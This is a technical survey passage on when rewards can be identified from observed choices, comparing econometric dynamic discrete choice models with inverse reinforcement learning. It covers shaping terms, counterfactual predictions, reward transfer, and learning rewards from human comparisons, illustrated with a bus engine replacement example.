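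When the agent can get from every state-action pair to every other, a long enough horizon provides these paths if and only if no integer greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. One pair that the agent can repeat immediately is enough. Kim and colleagues give an algorithm that checks the condition in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. They leave random transitions as an open problem and note that these can make the reward completely unidentifiable. For instance, if every action leads to every state with equal probability, giving one state a reward 10 higher than the rest does not change behavior.

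Cao and colleagues, who extended this work to random transitions and to any known terminal reward, use two conditions:

- Full access: there is a date by which the agent, starting from a given state, could be in any state. Without it at some horizon, the reward cannot be identified up to a single constant. For example, if a driver is always at the depot in odd periods and with a customer in even ones, raising all depot rewards by the same amount affects every plan equally.
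- Full action rank: for each sequence of actions, the analyst calculates the expected number of discounted visits to each state. There must be |S| sequences whose visit counts are linearly independent.

Let v(s) be the value of state s in the final period. Choices in that period determine the rewards up to the unknown v(s). For any sequence of actions, the value of the starting state equals a known number plus the sum of v(s) weighted by the expected visit counts. This starting value is the same for every sequence, so comparing sequences gives linear equations for v. Cao and colleagues prove that, given full access, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if full action rank holds.

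The graph with states A, B and C satisfies both conditions. Starting from A, the agent can return in two or three steps and reach every other state in one. Cao and colleagues show that a horizon of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 periods is sufficient, although four are enough when β = 0.9. With an infinite horizon, even a state-only reward was partly undetermined on this graph.

### What happens after the end

A final period helps identify the reward because shaping terms no longer cancel completely. After T periods, their discounted sum along a path is βᵀh(s_T) − h(s₀), and different plans can end in different states s_T. This argument requires the analyst to know the value of each final state.

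Suppose a good engine adds 1 to a bus's value when the company closes, but the analyst assumes that all buses are worthless then. The analyst will conclude that replacing a good engine costs 1 more than replacing a worn one. Observing more periods cannot reveal the mistake, because shaping the reward by the omitted terminal value produces the same choices in every period. The analyst still has to supply one number per state, as with a reference action, but each number is now the state's value after the final period.

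Terminal values are easy to justify in a laboratory game with an announced number of rounds and no later consequences. They are harder to justify for a worker close to retirement, whose savings will matter afterwards and whose health may make the same job less pleasant each year. Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who study mice in a maze to let the animals stay still, which guarantees a cycle of length one. But the theorem also requires the mouse to know when the session will end and to value cheese equally throughout. Robots with fixed-length tasks may meet these conditions, but many follow the same policy regardless of the time, so their behavior near the end provides no extra information.

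### Short panels and finite dependence

Economists rarely observe a whole career or a firm's whole life. In the engine example, an analyst whose data stopped three periods before the horizon would see almost the same choices as with an infinite horizon. Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, study data that stop before the agent's horizon. They let rewards vary over time and show that, if the data cover the full horizon, knowing one action's reward in every state and period identifies the other actions' rewards. If the data stop earlier, the value of each state at the end of the sample is also unknown.

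One of their remedies is to assume that the reward stays constant while the transitions or the remaining horizon change. Kim and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used the same restriction eight years later. The conditions on cycles and visit counts seem to originate in the machine learning papers. Kim and colleagues cite the 2020 version of the econometric paper and remark that the econometric work is not widely known among inverse reinforcement learning researchers.

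Another remedy is finite dependence, which means that suitable later choices can erase the effects of today's choice within a few periods. Replacing an engine does this in one step. Compare a manager who keeps the engine now and replaces it next period with one who replaces it in both periods. Both then have a good engine, so all later values cancel. If replacement has reward zero, the reward of keeping is

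r(s,K) = log [πₜ(K|s)/πₜ(R|s)] + β {E[log πₜ₊₁(R|s′) | s,K] − E[log πₜ₊₁(R|s′) | s,R]}

For a good engine with the stationary choice probabilities, the formula gives 2.20 + 0.9 × (−1.50 + 2.30) = 2.92, as before. The analyst needs only two consecutive periods of data and does not have to know when the problem ends. They cannot apply the formula in the last observed period, because the next period's choices are missing.

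Finite dependence resembles the finite-horizon theorems but solves a different problem, which is missing data on the future. The analyst still has to know the reward of replacement. A terminal action such as leaving an industry works in the same way, because earlier events don't affect the agent's later payoffs in the model. An analyst can use the transition probabilities to check whether an environment has finite dependence. It is plausible for a replaceable machine or a robot that can return to its starting position, but less so for education, whose effects can last a lifetime.

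If no actual plan makes the later values cancel, Arcidiacono and Miller allow weighted combinations of actions in which weights can be negative or greater than one. The agent could never carry out such a combination, but the equations still hold. Cao and colleagues use a similar method in their result for random transitions, combining actions with arbitrary weights to imitate a deterministic move to each possible next state.

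The published version, also titled *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2020), shows that some predictions are possible even when the rewards are not identified. Short panels identify the response to a temporary change in payoffs, but generally not the response to a change in transitions, unless repeating a single action is enough to produce finite dependence.

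### Rewards with few parameters

Econometricians also restrict rewards by assuming a formula for them, as Rust did when he wrote running costs as a function of mileage. Suppose the cost of running an engine is proportional to its mileage, a worn engine has twice the mileage of a good one, and replacement always costs the same. The two unknown parameters are then the cost per unit of mileage and the cost of replacement. The observed choices imply running costs of 1.47 for a good engine and 2.95 for a worn one, and a replacement cost of 4.39. The formula also determines the additive constant in the rewards, because it sets the running cost to zero at zero mileage.

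If costs are proportional to the square of mileage instead, the running costs are 0.49 and 1.96 and the replacement cost is 3.41. Both formulas fit the choices exactly and imply the same differences between rewards, so whether replacement costs 4.39 or 3.41 depends only on the assumed shape of the cost curve.

In both fields, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features is identified if and only if no combination of those features with at least one nonzero weight is a shaping term. A large neural network usually doesn't restrict the reward in this way, because it can approximate both shaping terms and the true reward.

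The formula is easiest to defend when the features are quantities the agent is known to care about, such as a firm's profits or a robot's energy use. With many mileage levels and only two parameters, the data could also show that a formula is wrong, but with two levels the proportional and squared costs fit equally well.

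## Counterfactual predictions and reward transfer

The proportional and squared cost formulas imply different replacement costs, and the engine data cannot show which is right. But both formulas give the same prediction of how the manager would respond to a subsidy of 0.5 per replacement, so an analyst who only wants that prediction does not need to choose between them. Rewards that fit the same data differ by potential shaping, so a counterfactual prediction of behavior is identified if their difference is still a shaping term after the change.

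### A subsidy and a change in wear

If two observationally equivalent rewards differ by β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s), adding the same known amounts to both leaves that difference unchanged. If the environment also stays the same, the difference is still a shaping term, so the two new rewards imply the same policy as each other.

If the transition probabilities change to p̃, the difference between the rewards still contains the old p. The two rewards then imply the same policy only if some function h̃ satisfies

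h(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) = h̃(s) − β Σₛ′ p̃(s′|s,a) h̃(s′) for all s and a

and the prediction is identified only if there is such an h̃ for every h. Cao and colleagues used the same equation to define value-distinguishing environments, but they wanted only constant functions to solve it. An environment in which the analyst can already predict behavior therefore adds nothing to what is known about the reward. In a value-distinguishing environment, which would reveal the reward up to a constant, the prediction depends on everything about the reward that is still undetermined, apart from its overall level.

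Here are both cases for the engine, using the reward with replacing fixed at zero and the one with keeping fixed at zero:

| | Replaces a good engine | Replaces a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10% | 50% |
| Subsidy of 0.5 per replacement, either reward | 14.3% | 57.6% |
| Keeping always wears out a good engine, replacing has reward 0 | 12.8% | 39.1% |
| Keeping always wears out a good engine, keeping has reward 0 | 8.3% | 57.0% |

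The last two lines are the policies that distinguished the two rewards at the hilly depot, but now the analyst has to predict behavior there without having observed it. The two rewards imply opposite changes in how often the manager replaces a worn engine. If replacing has reward zero, faster wear reduces the advantage of a good engine over a worn one, so replacing a worn engine becomes less attractive. If keeping has reward zero, a new engine sooner becomes a worn one, which is worth more under that reward, so replacement becomes more attractive. The long-run share of periods in which the company replaces an engine would rise from 29% now to 31% under the first reward and 38% under the second.

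Very few changes in transitions pass the test. If one action keeps its old transition probabilities, the equation for that action forces h̃ to equal h. The other actions must then have the same expected h under p̃ as under p, for every h, which is possible only if their transition probabilities haven't changed either. Replacement leads to a good engine even when engines wear faster, so its transition probabilities stay the same and this prediction had to fail.

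Victor Aguirregabiria proved the result for known amounts in 2010, for two actions and a finite horizon. In 2014 he and Junichi Suzuki, and separately Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, extended it to infinite horizons and proved that predictions generally fail when transitions change. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki studied a monopolist deciding whether to enter or leave a market. One of their predictions after a change in transitions went in the wrong direction.

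### One condition for many kinds of change

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives a condition that covers almost any change in rewards, transitions or available actions. It first circulated as a 2015 working paper with a longer title.

They begin with a reference action, whose rewards in all states form a vector r₀. For a given policy, the rewards of any other action a are then Mₐr₀ plus a vector that the analyst can compute from the data, where

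Mₐ = (I − βPₐ)(I − βP₀)⁻¹

and Pₐ and P₀ are the transition matrices of action a and the reference action. With replacement as the reference action, the first row of the engine's matrix is (1.45, −0.45). If the analyst raises r(g,R) by x and r(w,R) by y, then r(g,K) has to rise by 1.45x − 0.45y to leave the choices unchanged.

Now let the counterfactual turn each action's rewards rₐ into Hₐrₐ + cₐ, where the analyst chooses the matrix Hₐ and the vector cₐ. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the new policy is identified if and only if

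HₐMₐ = M̃ₐH₀ for every action a other than the reference action,

where M̃ₐ is the matrix for the new environment. Both sides start from an adjustment to the reference rewards. The left side shows how the adjustment alters the changed rewards of action a, and the right side how those rewards would have to alter to leave the new choices the same.

The subsidy changes only cₐ, which does not appear in the condition, so the condition still holds. Faster wear changes the first row of the engine's matrix to (1.9, −0.9). The condition then requires 1.45x − 0.45y to equal 1.9x − 0.9y, which holds only when x = y. The prediction therefore depends on how the reward of replacement differs between good and worn engines, and we can't infer that difference from the choices.

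Counterfactual predictions are usually not identified under a new discount factor either, because it also changes the matrix. Switching to a different known shock distribution does not prevent identification. If the new rewards are a nonlinear function of the old ones, derivatives replace the matrices Hₐ, and the condition must hold at every reward that fits the data, which is hard to satisfy.

### Percentages, bans and new options

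Governments often subsidize a percentage of a cost instead of paying a fixed amount. Percentages are harder to handle because 10% of an unknown cost is itself unknown. Here is what three observationally equivalent rewards imply about a subsidy that multiplies the reward of replacement by 0.9:

| Original reward | Replaces a good engine | Replaces a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing costs 5 | 14.3% | 57.6% |
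| Replacing has reward 0 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Keeping has reward 0 | 12.0% | 49.2% |

If replacing costs 5, the subsidy is worth 0.5 and has the same effect as before. If replacing has zero reward, the subsidy is worth nothing. In the last row, the manager gets a positive reward from replacing worn engines, so the subsidy reduces that reward and slightly discourages replacement.

Rust used his model to calculate how demand for replacement engines would vary with their cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that choices alone do not identify the result if replacement costs may depend on mileage and all change by the same percentage, for example because mechanics' wages rise. Rust could make the prediction because he assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and that running costs are zero at zero mileage.

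According to the theorem on proportional changes, behavior after a percentage change in rewards is identified only if the percentage is the same for every action in a state. If the percentage differs between states, the transitions must also meet conditions that realistic models rarely satisfy. Very few changes of the form Hₐrₐ + cₐ, or more general ones that mix the rewards of different actions and states, allow behavior to be identified regardless of the transitions. An analyst can always add known amounts to the rewards, multiply them all by the same number, or add the same constant to all of them, which doesn't affect behavior.

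Economists also ask what one group would do if it had another group's rewards. Stephen Ryan, for example, asked what cement producers would do if they still faced the entry costs from before the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. If the analyst transfers the rewards of only some actions, as Ryan did, the group's new policy is not identified. If the analyst transfers the rewards of all actions, the new policy is identified only if the matrices Mₐ are the same for both groups, as they are when both face the same transition probabilities.

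Predictions are easier to identify when the counterfactual bans an action. If head office forbids the manager to replace good engines, he replaces 47.6% of worn ones under both engine rewards, down from 50%. The ban doesn't change the rewards or transitions of the remaining choices, so the two rewards still differ by a shaping term. Some bans also remove states. For example, a firm that can no longer enter a market can no longer be a recent entrant. The prediction then depends on where the model sends agents who would have reached those states. It is still identified in standard entry models, where the state records only last period's action and market conditions outside the firm's control.

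Choices among the old actions can supply a new action's reward only if the new action resembles a mixture of the old ones. For example, the company might introduce a partial overhaul whose reward is the average of the rewards for keeping and replacing, plus a known amount. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' condition then also requires the overhaul's probability of leading to each next state to be the average of the probabilities for keeping and replacing. An option unlike the old ones, such as an electric bus, would require outside information about its reward.

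### Predicting welfare

A subsidy's effect on welfare is the change in V(s), and identifying it requires more than identifying behavior. Two observationally equivalent rewards have value functions that differ by some function of the state, h. After a change under which predicted behavior is still identified, the two value functions differ by some function h̃. Both rewards imply the same change in welfare only if h̃ equals h.

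This holds for the subsidy of 0.5. Under either engine reward, it is worth 1.45 to a manager who starts with a good engine and 1.66 to one who starts with a worn engine. The ban on replacing good engines makes these managers worse off by 0.57 and 0.47, respectively, under either reward.

If all rewards double, the new behavior is identified but the change in welfare is not. Such a doubling might represent a manager whose decisions become less sensitive to passing shocks. Both engine rewards predict that he will replace 1.5% of good engines and 60.5% of worn ones. But doubling the rewards also doubles h, so the predicted welfare gain for a manager with a good engine is 18.9 if replacing has reward zero and 1.8 if keeping has reward zero.

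### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues computed the size of such errors for a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active. Entering costs 9, leaving brings in a scrap value of 10, and an active firm pays a fixed cost of 5.5 per period. Demand is high, medium or low, and the analyst knows the operating profit at each level. To estimate the remaining rewards, researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

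Both assumptions fit the firm's behavior exactly but distort the other costs. With a scrap value of zero, the estimated entry cost is −0.5, so the firm appears to be paid for entering. With a fixed cost of zero, the estimated entry cost is 113.5 and the scrap value is 120. The table gives predictions at medium demand, where an inactive firm originally enters 87.5% of the time and an active one stays 80.9% of the time.

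| Change | Firm's choice | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost falls by 0.9 | Enters | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| | Stays | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Entry cost falls by 10% | Enters | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| | Stays | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| All demand levels become equally likely | Enters | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| | Stays | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
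| Entry cost of a more profitable market | Enters | 95.1% | 90.8% | 100% |
| | Stays | 36.9% | 66.7% | 0% |

In the true model, a 10% cut in the entry cost saves the firm 0.9 per entry, and it also makes leaving more attractive because coming back is cheaper. When the estimated entry cost is negative, the same cut acts as a tax on entry. When the estimate is 113.5, the cut saves more than 11 per entry, so the firm enters and leaves repeatedly to collect it. For an inactive firm at medium demand, the true welfare gain is 5.4, but it is −0.3 in the first estimated model and 88.8 in the second.

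The third change affects transitions but is still identified, because the analyst has assumed more about the reward. The unknown costs don't depend on demand, so the only remaining shaping terms are functions of whether the firm was active last period. The firm cannot influence demand, so new demand probabilities leave these terms unchanged. Rolland and colleagues' investment experiment failed to identify the reward for the same reason.

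Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that most published counterfactuals about more volatile or generally higher demand are of this kind, and are therefore identified if the assumed form of the reward is correct, which is a substantial condition. In shipping, where prices for new and demolished ships are available, Myrto Kalouptsidi found in 2014 that scrap values vary greatly with market conditions. If a firm's scrap value depends on demand in a way the analyst doesn't know, the third prediction in the table can no longer be relied on.

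### Crops and fertilizer

Their second application uses satellite data on whether American fields were planted with crops. One part of the owner's payoff depends on measured crop returns, and the other is the cost of switching between uses, which depends on how long the field has been out of crops. An earlier study by Paul Scott set the switching payoffs for not planting crops to zero in every state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared this assumption with an estimate based on land sales. If the price of a field equals its value to the owner, sale prices supply the one number per state that choices leave undetermined.

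The two methods gave different estimates of planting costs. With the zeros, planting cost $722 per acre on a field that had crops the year before and $2,584 on one that had been out of crops for a year. With land prices, the costs were $1,229 and $1,119, which fits the idea that a year's rest helps the soil. A statistical test rejected the zeros.

Both methods predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. The coefficient on returns is identified from how owners react when returns vary. It also converts reward into dollars, with one unit worth about $734 per acre.

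They then simulated a fertilizer tax by raising the cost of replanting a field without a break. The increase was a tenth of the estimated benefit of leaving the field out of crops for a year. Long-run cropland fell by 16% in the model with land prices but rose by 32% in the model with the zeros, where the estimated benefit was negative and the tax therefore became a subsidy.

The comparison shows that setting a payoff to zero by convention can reverse a policy prediction in real data, but it is weaker evidence that the land-price prediction is right. The test assumes that sale prices measure owners' values, which holds in a market with many identical buyers. The confidence intervals are also wide. For planting after a year out of crops, the interval for the land-price estimate runs from $284 to $4,020.

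### From one change to every environment

An economist usually has a particular tax or subsidy in mind, but a robot's designer may not know where the robot will work, and so wants a reward that will still produce good behavior in environments nobody has specified. Fu and colleagues made rewards depend only on the state for this purpose.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward exactly transferable to a set of transition laws if, under each of them, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is also optimal for the expert's true reward. They proved that identifying the expert's reward up to a constant is necessary and sufficient to guarantee exact transfer to any set that contains some transition law and all laws sufficiently close to it, whether the set is a small neighborhood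 or includes every transition law.

For softmax policies, the necessity follows from the equation for changed transitions. If the learned reward differs from the true one by shaping with a function h, and the transitions change for one action but not another, then h̃ must equal h, as before. The change therefore must not affect the expected value of h. The neighborhood includes changes that move a little probability from any next state to any other, and the expected value stays the same under all of them only if h is constant.

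The conditions in the two fields differ in how much ambiguity about the reward they tolerate:

| Goal | Ambiguity that does no harm |
|---|---|
| Predict behavior after adding known amounts to the reward | All shaping terms of the original environment |
| Predict behavior in one new environment | Terms that are shaping terms in both environments |
| Transfer to all environments near a given one | Constants |
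| Predict the effect of changing one action's reward by a percentage | None in general |

For changes in transitions, transfer theory has the stronger requirement. A reward that meets it also gives the right answer for any new environment, whereas identifying the answer for one environment does not identify it for neighboring ones. But the last row requires more than transfer theory does. In the table for the 10% subsidy, the first two rewards differ only by a constant of 5 and imply the same policy under all transition laws, yet one predicts a large effect of the subsidy and the other predicts none.

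### Rewards that are nearly right

Exact results assume that the analyst knows each expert's policy. With a finite number of demonstrations, the analyst can only find a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be badly wrong even when two environments satisfy Rolland and colleagues' rank condition.

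In one example, an agent moves between two states and earns 1 for each period it spends in one of them. In the first environment, its actions have no influence on the next state. In the second, one action in one state has a slight influence, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition however small it is. Reversing the sign of the reward penalizes the state that was rewarded. Under this reversed reward, the expert's policy is still exactly optimal in the first environment, because actions have no effect there, and it is nearly optimal in the second. In a new environment where actions have more influence, a policy trained on the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the best total under the original reward.

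"Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. The shaping terms of each environment form a linear subspace, and principal angles measure how far apart two such subspaces are. Both subspaces contain the constants, so let θ be the smallest principal angle between them after setting the constants aside. If a reward error is within distance d of both subspaces, its size, ignoring constants, is at most d/sin(θ/2). The loss from a small reward error grows with the square of the error, so the worst loss in a new environment grows roughly in proportion to 1/sin²(θ/2).

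The angle between the original depot and the hilly one is 12.4 degrees. If a good engine at the second depot stayed good with probability 0.49 instead of zero, the angle would be 0.3 degrees and the bound on the loss would be about 1,600 times as large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if a reward makes both experts sufficiently close to optimal, and the experts' environments differ enough, the reward transfers to every transition law with an error below a chosen limit. They also give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a reward under which all K experts are within ε̂ of optimal, in a number of steps proportional to K²/ε̂².

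Another of their theorems concerns a single expert and small changes in the environment. Under the strict econometric test, the new policy is not identified even if the chance that a good engine stays good only falls from 0.5 to 0.49. Yet the two engine rewards predict that the manager will replace 49.7% and 50.2% of worn engines, respectively, a difference that few companies would care about. An approximate bound can show that such a prediction is good enough.

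It can do so only if the analyst limits how large rewards can be, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do. The choices at the first depot are compatible with a good engine being worth 100 more than a worn one. If it were, the small change in wear would have the same immediate effect as a penalty of 0.9 for keeping a good engine. Econometricians get their stricter answer because they consider all rewards that fit the data.

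*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between transfer to one named environment and transfer to every possible environment. The learner can ask the expert for demonstrations in any environment on a fixed list, and it tries to learn a reward that works in all the environments on that list. The expert's horizon is finite, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. At first the learner requests demonstrations from each environment in turn. Once its estimate is reliable enough, it always chooses the environment whose demonstrations would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

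After n rounds, the largest loss across the list is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many environments are on the list. The same rate holds for environments outside the list, except for an error that more data cannot remove. It comes from shaping terms shared by the listed environments and from states that the agent cannot reach in any of them. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

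### Estimating a reward in one place and using it in another

Even with an agreed normalization, the analyst has to estimate the reward from limited data before using it elsewhere. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) examine how errors in this estimate affect the policy computed from it. They aim to find the best policy for a target environment, using expert decisions from a source environment and ordinary records of transitions from the target. They normalize the reward as in GenPQR. The two environments may differ in transition probabilities, discount factor and noise scale.

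The obvious method, which they call modular, first estimates the source reward and then solves the target problem as if that estimate were exact. Estimation algorithms rarely solve the source's Bellman equation perfectly, and the remaining gap enters the target problem as a false reward. The coupled method solves both sets of equations together. Near the solution, this amounts to using the corrected target equation

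(gap in the target equation) + L × (gap in the source equation) = 0

where L converts a gap in the source equation into the reward error it causes. The correction cancels that error, except for effects of second order. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities of either environment remain, so coupling cannot make up for poor data about how the source environment works.

For both methods, Hao and colleagues prove upper bounds on the squared error in the target's Q. The bounds shrink with the square roots of the two sample sizes and differ in their constants. The loss from using the resulting policy is at most proportional to the square root of the bound. These guarantees assume that the data cover the situations that arise under the target policy, and the coupled method also needs source data on the states that matter in the target. Hao and colleagues say that coupling may not do better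 in every finite sample, because it solves a larger problem.

The experiments use a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. The target is the same simulator with a change in how patients respond. The table shows averages for 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, with low noise in the target.

| | Modular | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in Q | 5.41 | 3.17 |
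| Squared error in V, all states weighted equally | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Loss from using the estimated policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

Coupling made the estimated values far more accurate but improved the policy by less than 2%. At two higher noise levels, the policy improved by about 4% and 1%. Much of the modular method's error evidently does not change which treatment looks best, so the added accuracy would matter more to someone who needs the values themselves, for example to compare a treatment program's benefit with its cost.

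The theorems measure error relative to the reward that the normalization selects. If the analyst normalizes the wrong action, both methods converge to the wrong policy as the data grow.

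## Results that machine learning added

Econometricians proved most of the theorems about softmax choices first. Machine learning researchers went further on problems partly outside the shared model, such as inferring rewards from agents who never make mistakes, from human ratings instead of choices, and from experiments that the learner designs. Economists have studied problems related to all of these, so machine learning's new contribution is sometimes smaller than it looks.

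### Agents who always choose the best action

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards under which a given policy is exactly optimal. In their basic case the reward depends only on the state. Songhwai Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition by noting that today's reward is then the same for every action and cancels. The expert's action π(s) must therefore lead to the best average future:

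Σₛ′ p(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) for all s and a

Here V(s) is the discounted total reward from following π, without shocks. V is linear in the reward, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities. A reward of zero satisfies them because it makes both sides zero, and multiplying any solution by a positive number gives another solution.

Suppose the bus company's manager always keeps good engines and always replaces worn ones. If the reward depends only on the state, keeping good engines requires V(w) ≥ V(g), because keeping is the only choice that risks a worn engine. Replacing worn ones requires V(g) ≥ V(w). The two values must be equal, so only a constant reward fits, and every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

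Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied the full set of compatible rewards, including those that depend on the action. They wrote this set in an explicit form, which *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended to finite horizons. With an infinite horizon, a reward is compatible if and only if

r(s,a) = V(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a)

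for some function V and some gaps A(s,a), which are zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. (The 2022 paper prints a plus sign before the future values, which contradicts the Bellman equation.)

This is Cao and colleagues' formula with −A(s,a) in place of log π(a|s). With preference shocks, the analyst can calculate the gaps from choice frequencies. Without them, when an expert takes one action per state, |S| values and |S|(|A| − 1) gaps remain unknown. There are as many of these unknowns as there are rewards, and the data restrict only the signs of the gaps.

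Suppose that replacing the engine costs c in either state, running a good engine costs nothing, and running a worn one costs x. The manager's rule is optimal whenever c ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0.379c. If replacement costs 5, x must be at least 1.90, but it could also be 1,000.

Ng and Russell proposed using linear programming to find the reward that most separates the observed policy from other policies. One version of this method compares how often the agent visits each state. O'Briant (2024) shows in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this version can only estimate each reward as −1, 0 or 1, because the solution lies at a corner of the permitted range.

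O'Briant also compares preference shocks with "wind shocks", which early inverse reinforcement learning papers used to explain noisy behavior. In one setting, the agent takes the best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an action at random. With two actions, it then takes the better one 85% of the time whether that action is better by 0.01 or by 100, so the choice frequencies provide no information about how much better it is.

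O'Briant added preference shocks to a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004. The modified method was slightly less accurate than Rust's nested fixed point algorithm but up to 27 times faster. O'Briant describes the result as full identification, which depends on the shocks and on the assumption that payoffs vary only with the agent's location on a grid.

Ng and Russell's inequalities are a form of what economists call revealed preference. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a consumer's purchases at different prices are consistent with maximizing some utility function if and only if a system of inequalities has a solution. The theorem assumes that the consumer always wants more of something. Without that assumption, a constant utility function would be consistent with any purchases, just as a reward of zero makes every policy optimal in a dynamic setting.

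The dynamic inequalities seem to have appeared first in machine learning. In 2007, Patrick Bajari, Lanier Benkard and Jonathan Levin used very similar inequalities to estimate games between firms, requiring each firm's observed policy to be worth at least as much as the alternatives. Econometricians call such conditions moment inequalities when they hold only on average.

### What different kinds of data reveal

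Researchers can learn about a reward from demonstrations, or by showing a person two recordings of an agent and asking which is better. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what many such sources of information leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data.

A data source can be treated as a function of the reward, and rewards that produce the same output can be grouped together. One source reveals at least as much as another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other distinguishes. Similarly, an application of the reward tolerates a source's ambiguity if rewards in the same group always lead to the same result in that application.

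The table gives some of their results for rewards r(s,a,s′) that may depend on the next state. A path is a complete history from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite piece of a path. The table leaves out transitions that cannot occur or that the agent cannot reach, because the data contain no information about them.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Q-values | Redistribution across next states |
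| Softmax policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Exact total reward of each path | Shaping with h = 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of paths | Shaping with the same h in every starting state |
| Perfect rankings of lotteries over paths | The same shaping, and the unit of reward |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |

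Redistribution means changing how the reward depends on the next state without changing its average. For example, keeping a good engine might always earn 2, or it might earn 4 if the engine stays good and 0 if it wears out. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 2 in both cases, so the manager behaves the same way.

The result for softmax policies holds for the entropy-regularized agent and for Ramachandran and Amir's agent, which plans without noise. For the entropy-regularized agent, the shaping part is the set that Magnac and Thesmar found 20 years earlier. Skalse and colleagues cite Rust's 1994 chapter and other econometric work on identification, but not Magnac and Thesmar.

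Their results on comparisons are more original. They model a rater whose log odds of preferring one fragment to another equal a known constant times the difference in total reward. If the constant is 1 and the rater prefers a single transition to an empty fragment 73% of the time, the transition's reward is log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only that the reward is positive.

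Noise therefore helps here as preference shocks do, if the analyst knows its form. Rankings without noise may not even determine the best policy in a random environment. If a rater ranks three paths as good, middling and bad, the ranking does not reveal whether the rater would prefer an even gamble between the good and bad paths to the certainty of the middling one. Rankings of lotteries answer such questions, by the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Skalse and colleagues use in their proof.

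Ratings can also reveal things about the engine that the manager's choices can't, because the rater sees whether the engine wore out, while the manager has to choose before knowing. For example, two histories might both start with a good engine, which the manager keeps in the first period and replaces in every later one. In the first history the kept engine stays good, and in the second it wears out. Under the reward with replacing fixed at zero, both histories have the same total, so a noisy rater would choose each half the time. With keeping fixed at zero, the second history is worth 2.41 more, so the rater would prefer it 92% of the time.

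This example conflicts with an appendix to the paper, where Skalse and colleagues say that if rewards depend only on s and a, redistribution disappears and softmax policies leave the same ambiguity as noisy comparisons of paths. Redistribution on its own does disappear, but rewards can still differ by shaping terms averaged over next states, as in the econometric theorem. The two engine rewards differ by such a term, and only the ratings distinguish them.

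Most of the sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but transfer to a new environment is harder. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an analyst knows only the Q-values from one environment, then for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, the average reward in the new environment could be any number. Suppose keeping a good engine earns 165.3 if it stays good and −161.3 if it wears out. The average reward is 2 with even odds, but it rises to about 100 if better oil raises the chance of staying good to 0.8.

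Econometric models usually avoid this problem by writing the reward as r(s,a), which assumes that the outcome has no direct effect on payoffs. Under that assumption the Q-values identify the reward, and the remaining source of error in transfer is the averaged shaping term from the previous section. The theorem is therefore stronger than the econometric one mainly because it allows a larger class of reward functions.

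Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two data sources always reveals more about the reward than either does alone, provided neither reveals everything the other does. For example, Q-values rule out shaping but not redistribution, while total rewards along complete paths rule out redistribution but not shaping. Economists similarly combine survey answers with observed choices. Skalse and colleagues credit the econometricians Charles Manski and Elie Tamer with the approach of describing ambiguity instead of making assumptions to remove it. Ordering data sources by the reward transformations they cannot rule out seems to be new.

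### When the model of the agent is wrong

All these results assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into behavior. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate dropped this assumption. They call a model of behavior robust to a certain kind of error if the reward inferred with it is equivalent to the true reward despite that error. In 2024 they extended the analysis to approximately correct rewards, using the STARC distance to measure how far apart two rewards are, and concluded that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

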